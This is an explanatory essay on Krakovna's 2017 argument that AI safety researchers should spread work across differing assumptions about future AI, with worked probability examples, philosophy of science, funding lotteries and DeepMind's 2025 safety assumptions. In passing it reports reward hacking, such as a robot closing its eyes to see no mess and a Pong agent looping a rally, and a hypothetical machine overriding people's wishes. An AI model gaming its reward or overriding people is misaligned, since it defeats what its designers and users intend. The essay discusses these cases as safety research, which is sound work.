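# Victoria Krakovna's "Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research"

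## What did Krakovna argue in 2017?

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* is a short essay by Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the safety team at the AI company DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. Krakovna published it on her blog, Deep Safety, and the Institute posted it on its site on August 17, 2017. The essay is about AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm their designers did not intend. It focuses on general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. No such system existed at the time, so anyone working on its safety had to start from assumptions about how it would work.

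Krakovna argued that different teams should start from different assumptions about future AI, instead of all backing the most likely one. Under this portfolio approach, some of the work will probably prove useless, but it is more likely that at least one team has been working on the right problem. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Victoria Krakovna*, she wrote that many of her own current assumptions were likely to be wrong and that her work might turn out to be "absolutely useless".

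The post surveys a small field from a researcher's perspective and identifies gaps in it. It contains no formal model or data. Krakovna attached no probabilities to the assumptions she listed and did not say how many teams should work on each one. She also did not discuss timelines (estimates of when general AI will arrive) or takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which may be fast or slow).

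### The field in 2016 and 2017

One camp studied safety problems in the machine learning of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed five problems that researchers could already study through experiments, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of the five matter most for Krakovna's post. Side effects are unwanted changes an AI system makes to its surroundings while pursuing its task, such as knocking over a vase to clean faster. Reward hacking is scoring well on the training objective in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The other three problems are supervising a system when careful checks are impractical to make often, letting it experiment without disaster, and keeping it reliable in surroundings unlike those of its training. Amodei and colleagues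 thought that arguing from extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation, and that it was usually more productive to start with practical faults in existing techniques.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked largely from first principles. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, as a set of connected problems based on a shared view of how AI will develop and what could go wrong. They held that no amount of good behaviour in tests is enough for a machine smarter than people. Designers also need a formal account of what problem the machine should solve and why the design solves it. They drew an analogy with chess, for which Claude Shannon described in 1950 an idealised player that searches the tree of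 all possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of one it would be hard to justify trusting any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence, so they studied questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

Both camps cited an experiment in which an evolutionary search program, set to produce a circuit that oscillates, instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein took it as a warning that a simplified test leaves out the resources a clever search will exploit. Amodei and colleagues counted it among many cases of unintended solutions. For reward hacking in general, they proposed building environments that would provoke it so that researchers could test remedies.

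The split was not clean. In July 2016, MIRI announced in *New paper* that it would give about half its research time to a second agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out that agenda, listing eight problems for powerful descendants of current machine learning systems. MIRI expected this work to help most if advanced AI came fairly soon and grew directly out of existing techniques. It said its older agenda made fewer assumptions about when and how advanced AI would arrive. It also described pursuing several directions at once as a hedge in case some of the problems proved unsolvable.

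Jessica Taylor, who led the newer work, came even closer to Krakovna's argument in a talk that MIRI published in February 2017, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Taylor said that the field was less likely to miss a key consideration if people worked on varied problems from varied perspectives. She also said that researchers can be more confident in a conclusion when fairly independent approaches reach similar ones, a benefit Krakovna did not mention. The basic idea was therefore already circulating by the summer of 2017. Krakovna's contribution was to sort the assumptions and name the ones that too few people were working on.

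A month before Krakovna's post, Jeff Kaufman (2017) summarized the main positions in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, as he understood them just over a week into a project on the subject. He thought most machine learning researchers considered general AI too distant to work on usefully. Others wanted to make current systems safer, expecting general AI to resemble them or at least lessons from them to carry over. A third group, which he associated mainly with MIRI, wanted theoretical foundations that would make it possible to prove systems safe. He saw the groups disagreeing over whether general AI will resemble current systems, whether theory can advance without constant testing in real systems, and whether safety requires proof.

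### Will general AI resemble current systems?

Krakovna began with the first of Kaufman's disputes, which concerns the similarity assumption. This assumption holds that general AI will use algorithms much like those of current systems, so safety findings will carry over. Her example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. These systems already game their rewards. She expected a general AI built this way to do the same in cleverer and less predictable ways, which gives researchers good reason to study the problem now.

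Krakovna wrote that people who hold the assumption often expect the remaining breakthroughs to be "compositional", meaning better combinations of existing parts. She pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Taylor and colleagues described it as combining neural networks, trained partly on examples and partly by reinforcement learning, with a method of searching through possible moves. If general AI is built that way, understanding how the parts fail will help in understanding how the whole system will fail.

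The similarity assumption therefore favours experiments, because tests on current systems provide imperfect evidence about the future systems that matter. A researcher who rejects the assumption has more reason to derive safety properties from first principles or work out which alternative designs would be safe, since experimental results may concern an algorithm that nobody will use.

Krakovna added that someone can think current systems are worth studying without believing that future ones will resemble them, since tests on current systems may teach something general even if the algorithms change. She gave no example, but the accidental radio would work as one. An evolved circuit has little in common with a neural network, yet both camps drew a lesson about AI from it. Experimental work is therefore less risky than it first appears, because some of it remains useful even if future systems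 turn out to be different.

She also drew a chart placing research groups along this axis and called it a tentative impression. In the text she said only that safety researchers in industry tended to assume more similarity than those at MIRI, and that views at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were particularly diverse. Kaufman had divided people a little differently. He thought views on similarity mainly separated researchers who believed it was too early to start from those improving current systems, while the experimenters and MIRI disagreed more about testing and proof. His version fits MIRI's own account better, since MIRI said its foundational work did not assume any particular design for future AI, which is a weaker position than expecting that design to be unfamiliar.

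Researchers who assume that future AI will resemble current systems still have to decide which current systems to study. Krakovna suggested comparing the safety of different kinds of reinforcement learning, such as systems that plan with an internal model of their surroundings and systems that work without one. She thought it might be good for someone to study less common methods too, such as evolution strategies, which improve a system by trying random variations and favouring those that do well.

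### Abstraction, specification and modularity

The rest of her map concerns which approaches to safety are promising, and it has three dimensions.

Level of abstraction means how generally researchers approach a safety problem, from listing specific rules to formalising a concept. Krakovna's main example was value learning, the problem of getting human values into a machine. The most concrete approach is for programmers to write down ethical constraints one by one. The most abstract is indirect normativity, in which they specify only a procedure for working out what people would want. She placed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning between the two. It treats value learning as a game in which a robot tries to serve a human's goals.

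She saw no need to choose one level of abstraction for everything. Designers could directly specify obvious and stable preferences, such as "breathable air", and keep the abstract methods for vague and contested concepts, such as "fairness" or "harm". Overlap between the two would provide useful redundancy. Air pollution is a kind of harm, so if the machine's concept of harm was wrong, the rule about air would still apply.

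For other problems she found the range of work too narrow. Most proposals for avoiding side effects sat at a middle level, and she wanted someone to formalise what a side effect is. The proposals in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* support her point. The simplest is to penalise any difference between the present state of the world and its starting state, but Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot trained this way would also resist changes caused by people or nature. Another is to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. They showed that this also fails, because a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment if the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Each measure captures part of what people mean by impact, but without a definition it is hard to tell how much it leaves out.

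Krakovna saw the opposite imbalance in research on reward hacking. She thought almost all the existing approaches were quite abstract and asked for more experiments. Amodei and colleagues had made the same complaint a year earlier.

The second dimension is whether to define a concept directly or have the system learn it from data. As an example of direct definition, Krakovna cited *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), in which Armstrong and Levinstein proposed giving an AI the objective *U = u − μR*. Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is a penalty for changing the world, and *μ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. In one of several definitions of *R* they tried, the world is described by a huge and varied set of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how probable each combination of values is if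 it is switched on and if it is not, and *R* is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any combination. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that no AI could gain much power without changing some of these quantities. Krakovna put the number of quantities at about 20 billion, apparently from a section heading that plays on the game of twenty questions. Armstrong and Levinstein's own estimate was "millions if not billions".

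Her example of learning was an experiment she knew from a draft. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers. It gave each clip a total reward, *r₁* or *r₂*, and calculated the probability that a person prefers the first clip as exp(*r₁*) / (exp(*r₁*) + exp(*r₂*)). Meanwhile, the system trained to maximise this predicted reward, and the next clips were taken from its new behaviour. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. It learned this without a written definition of a backflip, and it is not clear how anyone would write one.

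Krakovna wanted work from both angles. She doubted that direct definition would succeed on its own, but thought it could give researchers some idea of the ideal objective that a system trained on data only approximates. Christiano and colleagues give another reason to want such an idea. When they gathered human comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly, because the learned reward captured only part of the goal.

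Her third dimension was modularity, the extent to which an AI system consists of separately trained parts with limited jobs rather than being trained end to end. Engineers can restrict what each part of a modular system can do and use some parts to check others. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a similar defense against reward hacking, in which components trained on different objectives check one another. Krakovna noted that MIRI's foundational work concerned a single unified agent, and that one researcher, Eric Drexler, had done most of the work on modular systems, some of it not yet public. She hoped more people would work on the modular approach.

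### What the field was neglecting

Krakovna ended her survey with a list of assumptions that she considered relatively neglected:

- general AI will have a medium degree of similarity to current systems in its algorithms or architecture;
- it will use one of the less popular kinds of agent algorithm;
- it will be modular;
- some safety problems need a different level of abstraction from the usual one (higher for side effects, lower for reward hacking);
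- some need more direct definition, or more learning from data, than they were getting.

The list contains two kinds of claim. The first three entries are guesses about what engineers will build, which safety researchers mostly cannot control. The last two are judgements about which methods will work, which a team can revise as its results come in. Krakovna called them all assumptions and treated them alike.

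Krakovna judged a line of research by whether it "helps to cover the space of possible reasonable assumptions". She applied this rule to MIRI's research, which she described as somewhat controversial but quite useful, because it relied on a unique combination of assumptions that other groups were not exploring. She did not spell out the combination, but her remarks elsewhere in the post suggest little reliance on similarity, a preference for theory and a single unified agent. Under her rule, a reader could consider MIRI's assumptions less likely than those of the industry labs and still want the work to continue, provided the assumptions were reasonable. She did not say how to tell a reasonable assumption from an unreasonable one.

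Krakovna closed by crediting the Future of Life Institute's grants with diversifying the field by drawing in researchers from different backgrounds. She urged other funders to aim for the same, perhaps by holding a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. She had co-founded the Institute, so she was not a disinterested judge. The programme was broad. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported about $7 million for 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, with projects in computer science, law, policy and economics and one at MIRI. Open Philanthropy, which helped to fund the grants, later judged that they had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring areas to consider safety work, though it was unsure how large the benefit was. Krakovna's argument calls for researchers with different assumptions about general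 AI. Neither account shows that the newcomers differed in this way, and people from different disciplines may well share the same assumptions.

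## Is spreading research better than backing the best guess?

Krakovna's main argument for a portfolio was that it raises the chance that "at least some of us will be right". Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, but a team can start from a true assumption and still fail to solve its problem. Each team that works from an unlikely assumption also leaves one fewer working from the likeliest one. Whether a portfolio is better than backing the best guess therefore depends on how much that team would have added if it had worked from the likeliest assumption.

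### The comparison with investment

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of essays on how to steer the field, makes a fuller case for spreading research. It accepts that individual researchers often do best to specialise in whatever looks most valuable. But if they all do this and largely agree on what that is, the whole field backs one approach and has no alternative ready if it fails. The series compares the field to an investor, who would not put everything into the asset with the highest expected return. It recommends a few large bets and many small ones, but none on ideas with no real connection to the problem.

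The series' main example of a crowded bet is reinforcement learning. According to the series, safety researchers put a very large share of their effort into it until shortly before 2022. They did so partly because it seemed more general, since other kinds of learning problems can be recast as reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the wider field was focusing on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, often without any trial and error. The series argues that safety researchers might have done far better to switch to deep learning sooner.

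This example relies on hindsight and doesn't include figures on how many people worked on what. It also shows that a field can try to diversify and still leave out the option that turns out to matter. Krakovna's own suggestions in 2017 for variety among then-current systems were mostly comparisons between kinds of reinforcement learning.

The series also argues that safety depends on several factors, such as a technical method, its cost and the safety culture of the company using it. If these factors multiply, perfecting one achieves little while another is close to zero. That is a good reason to work on all of them, but it only weakly supports Krakovna's case. Her assumptions are mostly alternatives to each other, and work based on a false one does not make work based on a true one more effective.

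Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, thought the comparison with finance was a mistake. Investors diversify to reduce variance (the spread of possible results) and accept a lower average return in exchange. Nanda saw no reason for safety research to make that trade, because its goal is to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as possible on average. He thought the important questions were how much each extra person adds to a research agenda and what each person is unusually good at. He still leaned towards a diverse portfolio because of what the field would learn from it, but he did not think the answer was obvious.

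Nanda is right about variance. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the plan most likely to succeed is best for cautious and bold people alike. But his question about extra people can provide a reason to diversify.

### A worked example

Suppose that exactly one of three assumptions about future AI is true, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. There are ten teams. Each has an independent 0.2 chance of solving the safety problem, but only if its assumption is true. When *n* teams work from the true assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. If *a*, *b* and *c* teams work on the three assumptions, the overall chance of success is:

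0.60(1 − 0.8ᵃ) + 0.25(1 − 0.8ᵇ) + 0.15(1 − 0.8ᶜ)

| Split of teams | Chance that some team has the true assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10/0/0 | 0.60 | 0.536 |
| 4/3/3 | 1.00 | 0.549 |
| 6/3/1 | 1.00 | 0.595 |
| 7/3/0 | 0.85 | 0.596 |

If the only goal is for at least one team to be right, splitting the teams 4/3/3 or 6/3/1 fully achieves it, because both splits cover every assumption. But 4/3/3 does barely better overall than putting every team on the most likely assumption, and the split that does best overall leaves one assumption uncovered.

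The reason is diminishing returns, meaning each further team on an agenda adds less than the one before. The first team on the favourite adds 0.12 to the chance of success, but the tenth adds only 0.016, because its work matters only if the other nine have failed. A first team on the second assumption adds 0.05, so it is worth moving a team there even for someone who doesn't mind variance.

The third assumption narrowly misses getting one of the ten teams. A first team there would add 0.030, compared with 0.031 for the seventh team on the favourite, and an eleventh team should go there. Less likely assumptions would get a team only in a much larger field. If three assumptions shared the remaining 0.15 probability equally, none of them should get a team until twenty teams were already working on the first two.

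Krakovna's rule is to cover the reasonable assumptions, but a small field cannot cover them all. It needs at least rough probabilities to choose among them, and she did not give any. Her defence of MIRI's work is incomplete for the same reason.

### When should everyone back the favourite?

Philosophers of science had studied this problem for decades. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that one of two methods is more promising, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

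Kitcher worked out when such a community should divide. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the chances that the better and worse methods would succeed given unlimited effort. *N* is the number of researchers, and *k* measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. If returns diminish steadily, the community should divide when ln *p₁* − ln *p₂* < *kN*, and the number on the better method should be:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p₁* − ln *p₂*) / 2*k*

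The first two assumptions in the worked example fit this formula, with *k* = −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The left side of the inequality is then 0.88 and the right side is 2.23, so the teams should split up. The formula gives 6.96 teams for the favourite, which rounds to 7 and produces the 7/3 split.

The advice would reverse if each team had a 0.05 chance of success instead of 0.2. *kN* would fall to 0.51, and all ten teams should back the favourite, because nine teams that weak would probably all fail and the tenth would still be useful. In a small field, a very hard problem can therefore call for less variety.

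Returns can also rise before they fall. Nanda expected this at first, since it is hard to do research with nobody else in the field. He also thought that work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) might reduce risk only once it was fully mature. Suppose an agenda achieves nothing with fewer than eight teams but has a 0.5 chance of success with eight or more, provided its assumption is true. Then 10/0/0 gives a 0.30 chance of success and 6/3/1 gives none. With sixteen teams, the field could give two agendas eight teams each and raise the chance to 0.425.

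Kitcher found much the same with a smoother curve, on which progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined and then levels off. If one method can usefully absorb the whole workforce, everyone should work on the better method. Nanda did not know where diminishing returns begin in AI safety, and noted that the field was small compared with machine learning as a whole. Krakovna's post does not address where they begin, although her conclusion depends on it.

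Kitcher also suggested that ambition might spread researchers out better than high-mindedness. If the discoverer of the structure wins a prize, a chemist may choose the less promising method because fewer rivals are using it. This works when returns level off quickly, but it fails in the worked example. Suppose each team on a successful agenda is equally likely to get the credit. With all ten teams on the favourite, each has a 0.054 chance of getting it. A team that switched to the second assumption would have a 0.050 chance, so competition for credit would keep all ten on the favourite. This supports Krakovna's view that funders should encourage variety.

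### Learning, skills and adoption

The split in the example is final, but research also produces evidence about which assumption is true. If the field knew this in advance, it could put all ten teams on the right agenda and succeed with probability 0.89, compared with 0.60 for the best split without that knowledge. A team with little chance of solving the problem may therefore be worth funding if its results help other teams choose the right agenda. Researchers do sometimes change direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had turned from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks to more practical work that it could test on current models. But Kitcher noted that the difficulty of retraining can keep scientists from switching to the work where they would be most useful.

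Learning from results can also lead a field to drop alternatives too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that science needs "transient diversity", citing the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Serious work on the idea did not resume until the late 1970s, and two of the scientists who then established it won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

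Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing repeatedly between two methods, one very slightly better than the other. Each scientist used whichever method looked better so far and saw the results of some or all of the other scientists. When everyone saw all the results, a run of bad luck could turn the whole group against the better method, and then nobody gathered the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that shared less information found the better method more often. Stubborn initial beliefs also helped groups that shared everything. But when scientists were stubborn and also shared little information, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

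*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows that Zollman's claim that less communication can help depends heavily on the settings of the model. The claim is therefore weak support for telling real researchers to share less. The value of temporary variety has held up across more models. Krakovna explained which lines of research the field should start, but not when it should stop one. Kitcher saw some value in stopping late. He thought geology was better off because a few people, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift even after calculations in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to show that continents could not move.

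The ten teams in the example are also interchangeable, unlike real researchers. Nanda said he was much more productive at interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, than at anything else he had tried. Such differences can easily outweigh the gaps in the table. The seventh team on the favourite adds 0.031, but if its skills gave it a 0.3 chance of success on the third assumption, it would add 0.045 there. Teams on the same agenda also tend to share methods and training, so they may all fail for the same reason. Extra teams on that agenda would then add even less than the example suggests, which strengthens the case for spreading.

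Even a successful method reduces risk only if AI developers use it. If they would adopt a solution based on the third assumption only half the time, that assumption should count as if its probability were 0.075. Developers are probably more likely to adopt methods designed for systems they already build, which strengthens the case for backing the favourite if that is the assumption that AI will stay much as it is. *Pragmatic AI Safety* recommends work on safety culture, partly because it could make developers more willing to adopt whatever technical method succeeds.

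### Making fewer assumptions

In a portfolio, each team makes its own assumptions. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, proposed making as few as possible and choosing the unavoidable ones for safety. Worley would rather ignore a research programme that would have worked, delaying the benefits of safe AI, than trust one that unexpectedly fails, which could lead to catastrophe. Worley also pointed out that every extra assumption is one more way for a plan to fail.

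Worley applied the policy to two philosophical questions. The first was whether objective moral facts exist, and Worley advised leaving it open. A machine built to rely on moral facts might override people's wishes because of a fact that does not exist, while an undecided machine could adjust as it learned more.

The second test case was whether general AI will be conscious. The paper recommends assuming that it will be, even though it rates that assumption as the riskier one. Assuming that it will have no mind looks safer, because methods that work on a machine's algorithms and behaviour should not depend on the answer. But Worley believed those methods would fail anyway, because a system that optimises hard for a measure of human values will drift away from the values themselves. This shows a weak point in the policy, which holds only when all else is equal and was overridden in one of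 its two test cases by an estimate of what would work.

The worked example shows why Worley's concern still matters. On average, 4 of the ten teams work from a false assumption if all of them back the favourite, about 5 do under the 7/3/0 split, and 6.4 do under 4/3/3. These teams do no harm if everyone can recognise a failed solution, as Kitcher assumed, but otherwise each of them might produce a method that looks safe and is not. A field could demand strong evidence before anyone relies on a result, which would reduce this danger without narrowing its research.

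Research that needs fewer assumptions can also be worth including in a portfolio. Suppose six of ten teams work on the favourite assumption, three work on the second, and the last could pursue a method that works under all three assumptions. That method would need only about a 0.07 chance of success to be as useful as a seventh team on the favourite with a 0.2 chance.

### Choosing projects by lottery

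Krakovna's idea of a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check had some research behind it. She thanked Shahar Avin, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for feedback on her post. Two months earlier, he had submitted the paper later published as *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018).

Avin argued that expert reviewers can spot very good and very bad proposals but cannot reliably rank those in between. He drew on a study of 2,705 applications to Australia's medical research council in 2009, which tested how far each decision depended on chance differences between reviewers' scores. About 9% of the proposals were always above the funding line, 61% were always below it, and the other 29% were sometimes above and sometimes below. Ranking proposals also takes up researchers' time. They spent an estimated 550 working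 years preparing applications for a single round in 2012.

His alternative begins with a check that applicants have the minimum skills for the work. They then submit short proposals, which a panel sorts by expected merit. The funder supports the clear winners, rejects the clearly weak and draws lots among the rest, including proposals too unfamiliar for the panel to judge. Including unfamiliar proposals matters most for Krakovna's purpose, because reviewers tend to favour what they know. Avin's earlier *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015) argued that some randomness can counteract that bias.

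Several funders have tried awarding grants by lottery. Avin's *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) described two schemes in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, and Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) reports a new wave of them. The best evidence on whether a lottery changes what gets funded is an evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which Vingre reported on in *Funding high-risk research*. The programme draws lots among proposals that a jury has judged worth funding. Compared with the fund's ordinary grants, success depended less on how often the applicant's past work had been cited and more on signs of novelty. The results also varied more, and about a quarter of the winners said their projects had missed their original goals. But the programme also asks specifically for risky ideas and hides applicants' names, so the lottery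 may not explain all of these differences.

Avin listed cases where a lottery is a poor choice, and two could apply to AI safety. One is research that must answer a particular question on a short deadline. The other is a field where a result's impact depends on who produced it, which would be true of AI safety if AI companies mainly adopted work from people they already trusted.

A lottery also cannot fund proposals that nobody submits. If four-fifths of the eligible proposals share an assumption, on average four-fifths of the winners will share it too. A funder that wants to cover a neglected assumption may have to reserve money for it or help people develop new ideas. The AI safety company Conjecture tried the second approach with a research incubator called Refine. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that mentors were steering newcomers towards a few existing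 directions when the field needed many more. After the first group finished, Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* said no further groups were planned, partly because fully meeting the original goal would have taken more effort.

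## What if future AI differs from today's, or arrives sooner than expected?

In 2018 Jon Gauthier, a machine learning researcher, argued that a change of paradigm could make much of the existing safety work irrelevant. A paradigm here is the set of techniques engineers use to build AI systems, such as deep learning. Gauthier was referring to research on problems like side effects and reward design in current systems, which would help with far more powerful systems only if the similarity assumption holds.

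Gauthier compared the situation to New York in the 1890s, which had over a hundred thousand horses. Their manure fouled the streets and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A sensible engineer at the time would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers. Gauthier thought nobody in the age of horses could have foreseen these new problems.

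Safety researchers could make the same mistake by studying a problem that later vanishes. They could also choose a problem that lasts but produce a solution that works only for the old technology. Pedestrians were at risk of collisions in both eras, but the measures used against runaway horses were very different from airbags.

Gauthier listed features of machine learning that might not last:

- engineers train a system first and then deploy it;
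- the system learns by reinforcement learning;
- its world is a Markov decision process, where time moves in steps and what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action;
- its data come from a source whose statistics stay the same;
- it chooses among separate actions, not from a continuous range;
- its designers specify in advance what each action does;
- it learns by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that reduce its error;
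- it stores what it learns in a fixed set of adjustable numbers;
- it pursues distinct tasks or objectives;
- it learns and reasons by estimating probabilities.

Gauthier believed most of these would be obsolete within decades, but called that an intuition. One historical case shows that such a change can happen but not how often, and he admitted the probability was hard to quantify. He asked whether the field should diversify across possible changes or make its work depend less on the current paradigm. The first option is close to Krakovna's portfolio, and the second is close to Worley's policy of making fewer assumptions.

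### How Krakovna and Leike answered

Krakovna went through the list later that year at a discussion session in London with Jan Leike, who had worked on the backflip experiment. They gave each assumption two scores from 1 to 10, one for how much safety work in machine learning relied on it and one for how likely it was to hold for general AI. The worrying assumptions are those that score high on reliance and low on likelihood. Krakovna cautioned that the scores were quick intuitive judgements, and that she and Leike had not always been sure what an assumption meant.

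Only the assumption that actions are discrete worried them in this way. Krakovna was not sure even that one mattered much, because she expected researchers to find good ways of dividing continuous actions into discrete ones. The assumptions of training before deployment, Markov decision processes and unchanging data seemed useful for trying out safety methods and not hard to move beyond. Gradient descent and fixed sets of numbers mattered less, because much safety work is about choosing a good objective, whatever kind of system pursues it.

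They relied heavily on reinforcement learning and said they would be very surprised if general AI did without it. They defined it broadly, as any setup in which an agent acts in an environment and receives some kind of reward signal. This definition included even evolution strategies, one of the less common methods in Krakovna's 2017 post. An assumption this broad is likely to be true, but it gives less assurance that a particular safety method will carry over to future AI.

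They also thought the horse analogy was less discouraging than it looked. People in the age of carriages could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts, which would also have been useful for cars. Leike suggested that people then could have imagined extremely fast horses and come up with roads closed to pedestrians. Some of their worries would have been unfounded, such as the effect of high speed on the human body, but Krakovna considered that an acceptable downside of preparing early.

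The audience added an assumption that Gauthier had left out, that an agent is separate from its environment. Krakovna thought safety work relied heavily on this assumption, but that it was only moderately likely to hold. MIRI was already studying agents that are part of their environment, so the field had some of the variety she wanted here.

### How the list looks in 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built on language models, which learn first by predicting text and then through further training, including reinforcement learning. The assumption that Krakovna and Leike doubted has held so far. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. But tokens can spell out a computer program or an instruction to another tool, so the range of things the system can do is open-ended. Krakovna and Leike took the item about specified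 actions to mean that an agent cannot invent new ones, a description that no longer fits well.

Whether the item about distinct tasks still holds also depends on how one reads it. Krakovna took it to mean that engineers train an agent from scratch for a specific task, which is not how they make a general-purpose language model. Leike took it to mean that the system has some objective, possibly one as broad as winning human approval, and that reading still fits such models.

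Training before deployment remains the normal practice. *Position* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, criticises the habit of letting reinforcement learning agents stop learning once they are in use, because their environment keeps changing. Safety practice may depend on this habit more than Krakovna and Leike expected. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a model's tests, reviews and approvals all refer to one specific set of stored numbers. If the model keeps learning after release, those numbers change and the approvals no longer clearly apply. The safety method might still work, but people would need a new way to check it.

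Gradient descent is also still standard. Gauthier was talking about decades, so eight years cannot prove him wrong. Perhaps the most important change since 2018, which was not on his list, is that systems now learn a great deal from text before anyone gives them a reward. Krakovna had said that a change as big as the one from horses to cars would be deep learning or reinforcement learning becoming obsolete, and neither has become obsolete.

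Researchers can also study how the risks vary between kinds of AI without predicting which kind will become dominant. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* sorts features of AI systems by whether they are internal to the system, involve input from its environment, or concern its influence on that environment. One of its aims is to find out how less fashionable paradigms change the safety problem.

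### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Krakovna's laboratory, Google DeepMind, has since published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Krakovna was one of the core contributors. The plan rests on five assumptions.

The first assumption is that the current paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues define the paradigm as using ever more computation and data, turning them into abilities through learning and search, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. Several items on Gauthier's list could fail without ending the paradigm in this sense. Shah and colleagues give systems that barely learn and emulations of human minds as examples of real alternatives. They argue that the current approach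 has a strong record, no obvious barrier before 2030 and no serious rival. Heavy investment in chips and skills also makes it hard to displace. If learning and search remain central, developers will still need a reliable way to tell good actions from bad ones. The laboratory therefore studies amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

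The second assumption is that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. The best chess program's rating already implies an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. In some fields, people will not be able to supervise AI that surpasses them without help, and Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do most of the intellectual work of safety research.

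Third, they assume that timelines are uncertain and that very capable AI by 2030 is plausible. They therefore focus on what they call "anytime" methods, which developers could quickly apply to the systems they already build. They leave out theoretical work that might take many years.

The fourth assumption is that AI could speed up AI research enough to start a feedback loop. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a growth model from economics. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the research effort going into it, then:

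growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ / *A*^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder the software becomes to improve as it gets better. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the ratio of λ to β is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Leaving out the experiments that researchers need to run makes the model overestimate growth, while leaving out any increase in computing power makes it underestimate growth. Shah and colleagues conclude only that a feedback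 loop is plausible. If one began, people would have little time to react to new problems, so safety research would also need to use AI to speed up.

The fifth assumption, approximate continuity, is that AI abilities will not jump far ahead of the computation, data and research effort behind them. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, as long as those inputs also grow fast. If this holds, the laboratory can test its methods on each generation of AI and correct them before the next, without preparing for arbitrarily powerful systems now. The plan can tolerate sudden improvements that are moderate in size, rare and limited to particular skills.

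Shah and colleagues also consider two ways the first assumption could fail. If progress within the current paradigm stalls before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research will matter less, but there will also be less danger to prevent. If a new paradigm takes over, the danger will remain but many of their plans will no longer apply, and they say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

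The first failure could also lead to the second. Shah and colleagues argue that steady progress discourages investment in alternatives, which suggests that a long stall would encourage it. A stall would therefore be a good time to start studying the safety of possible replacements.

### Can one laboratory make a single bet?

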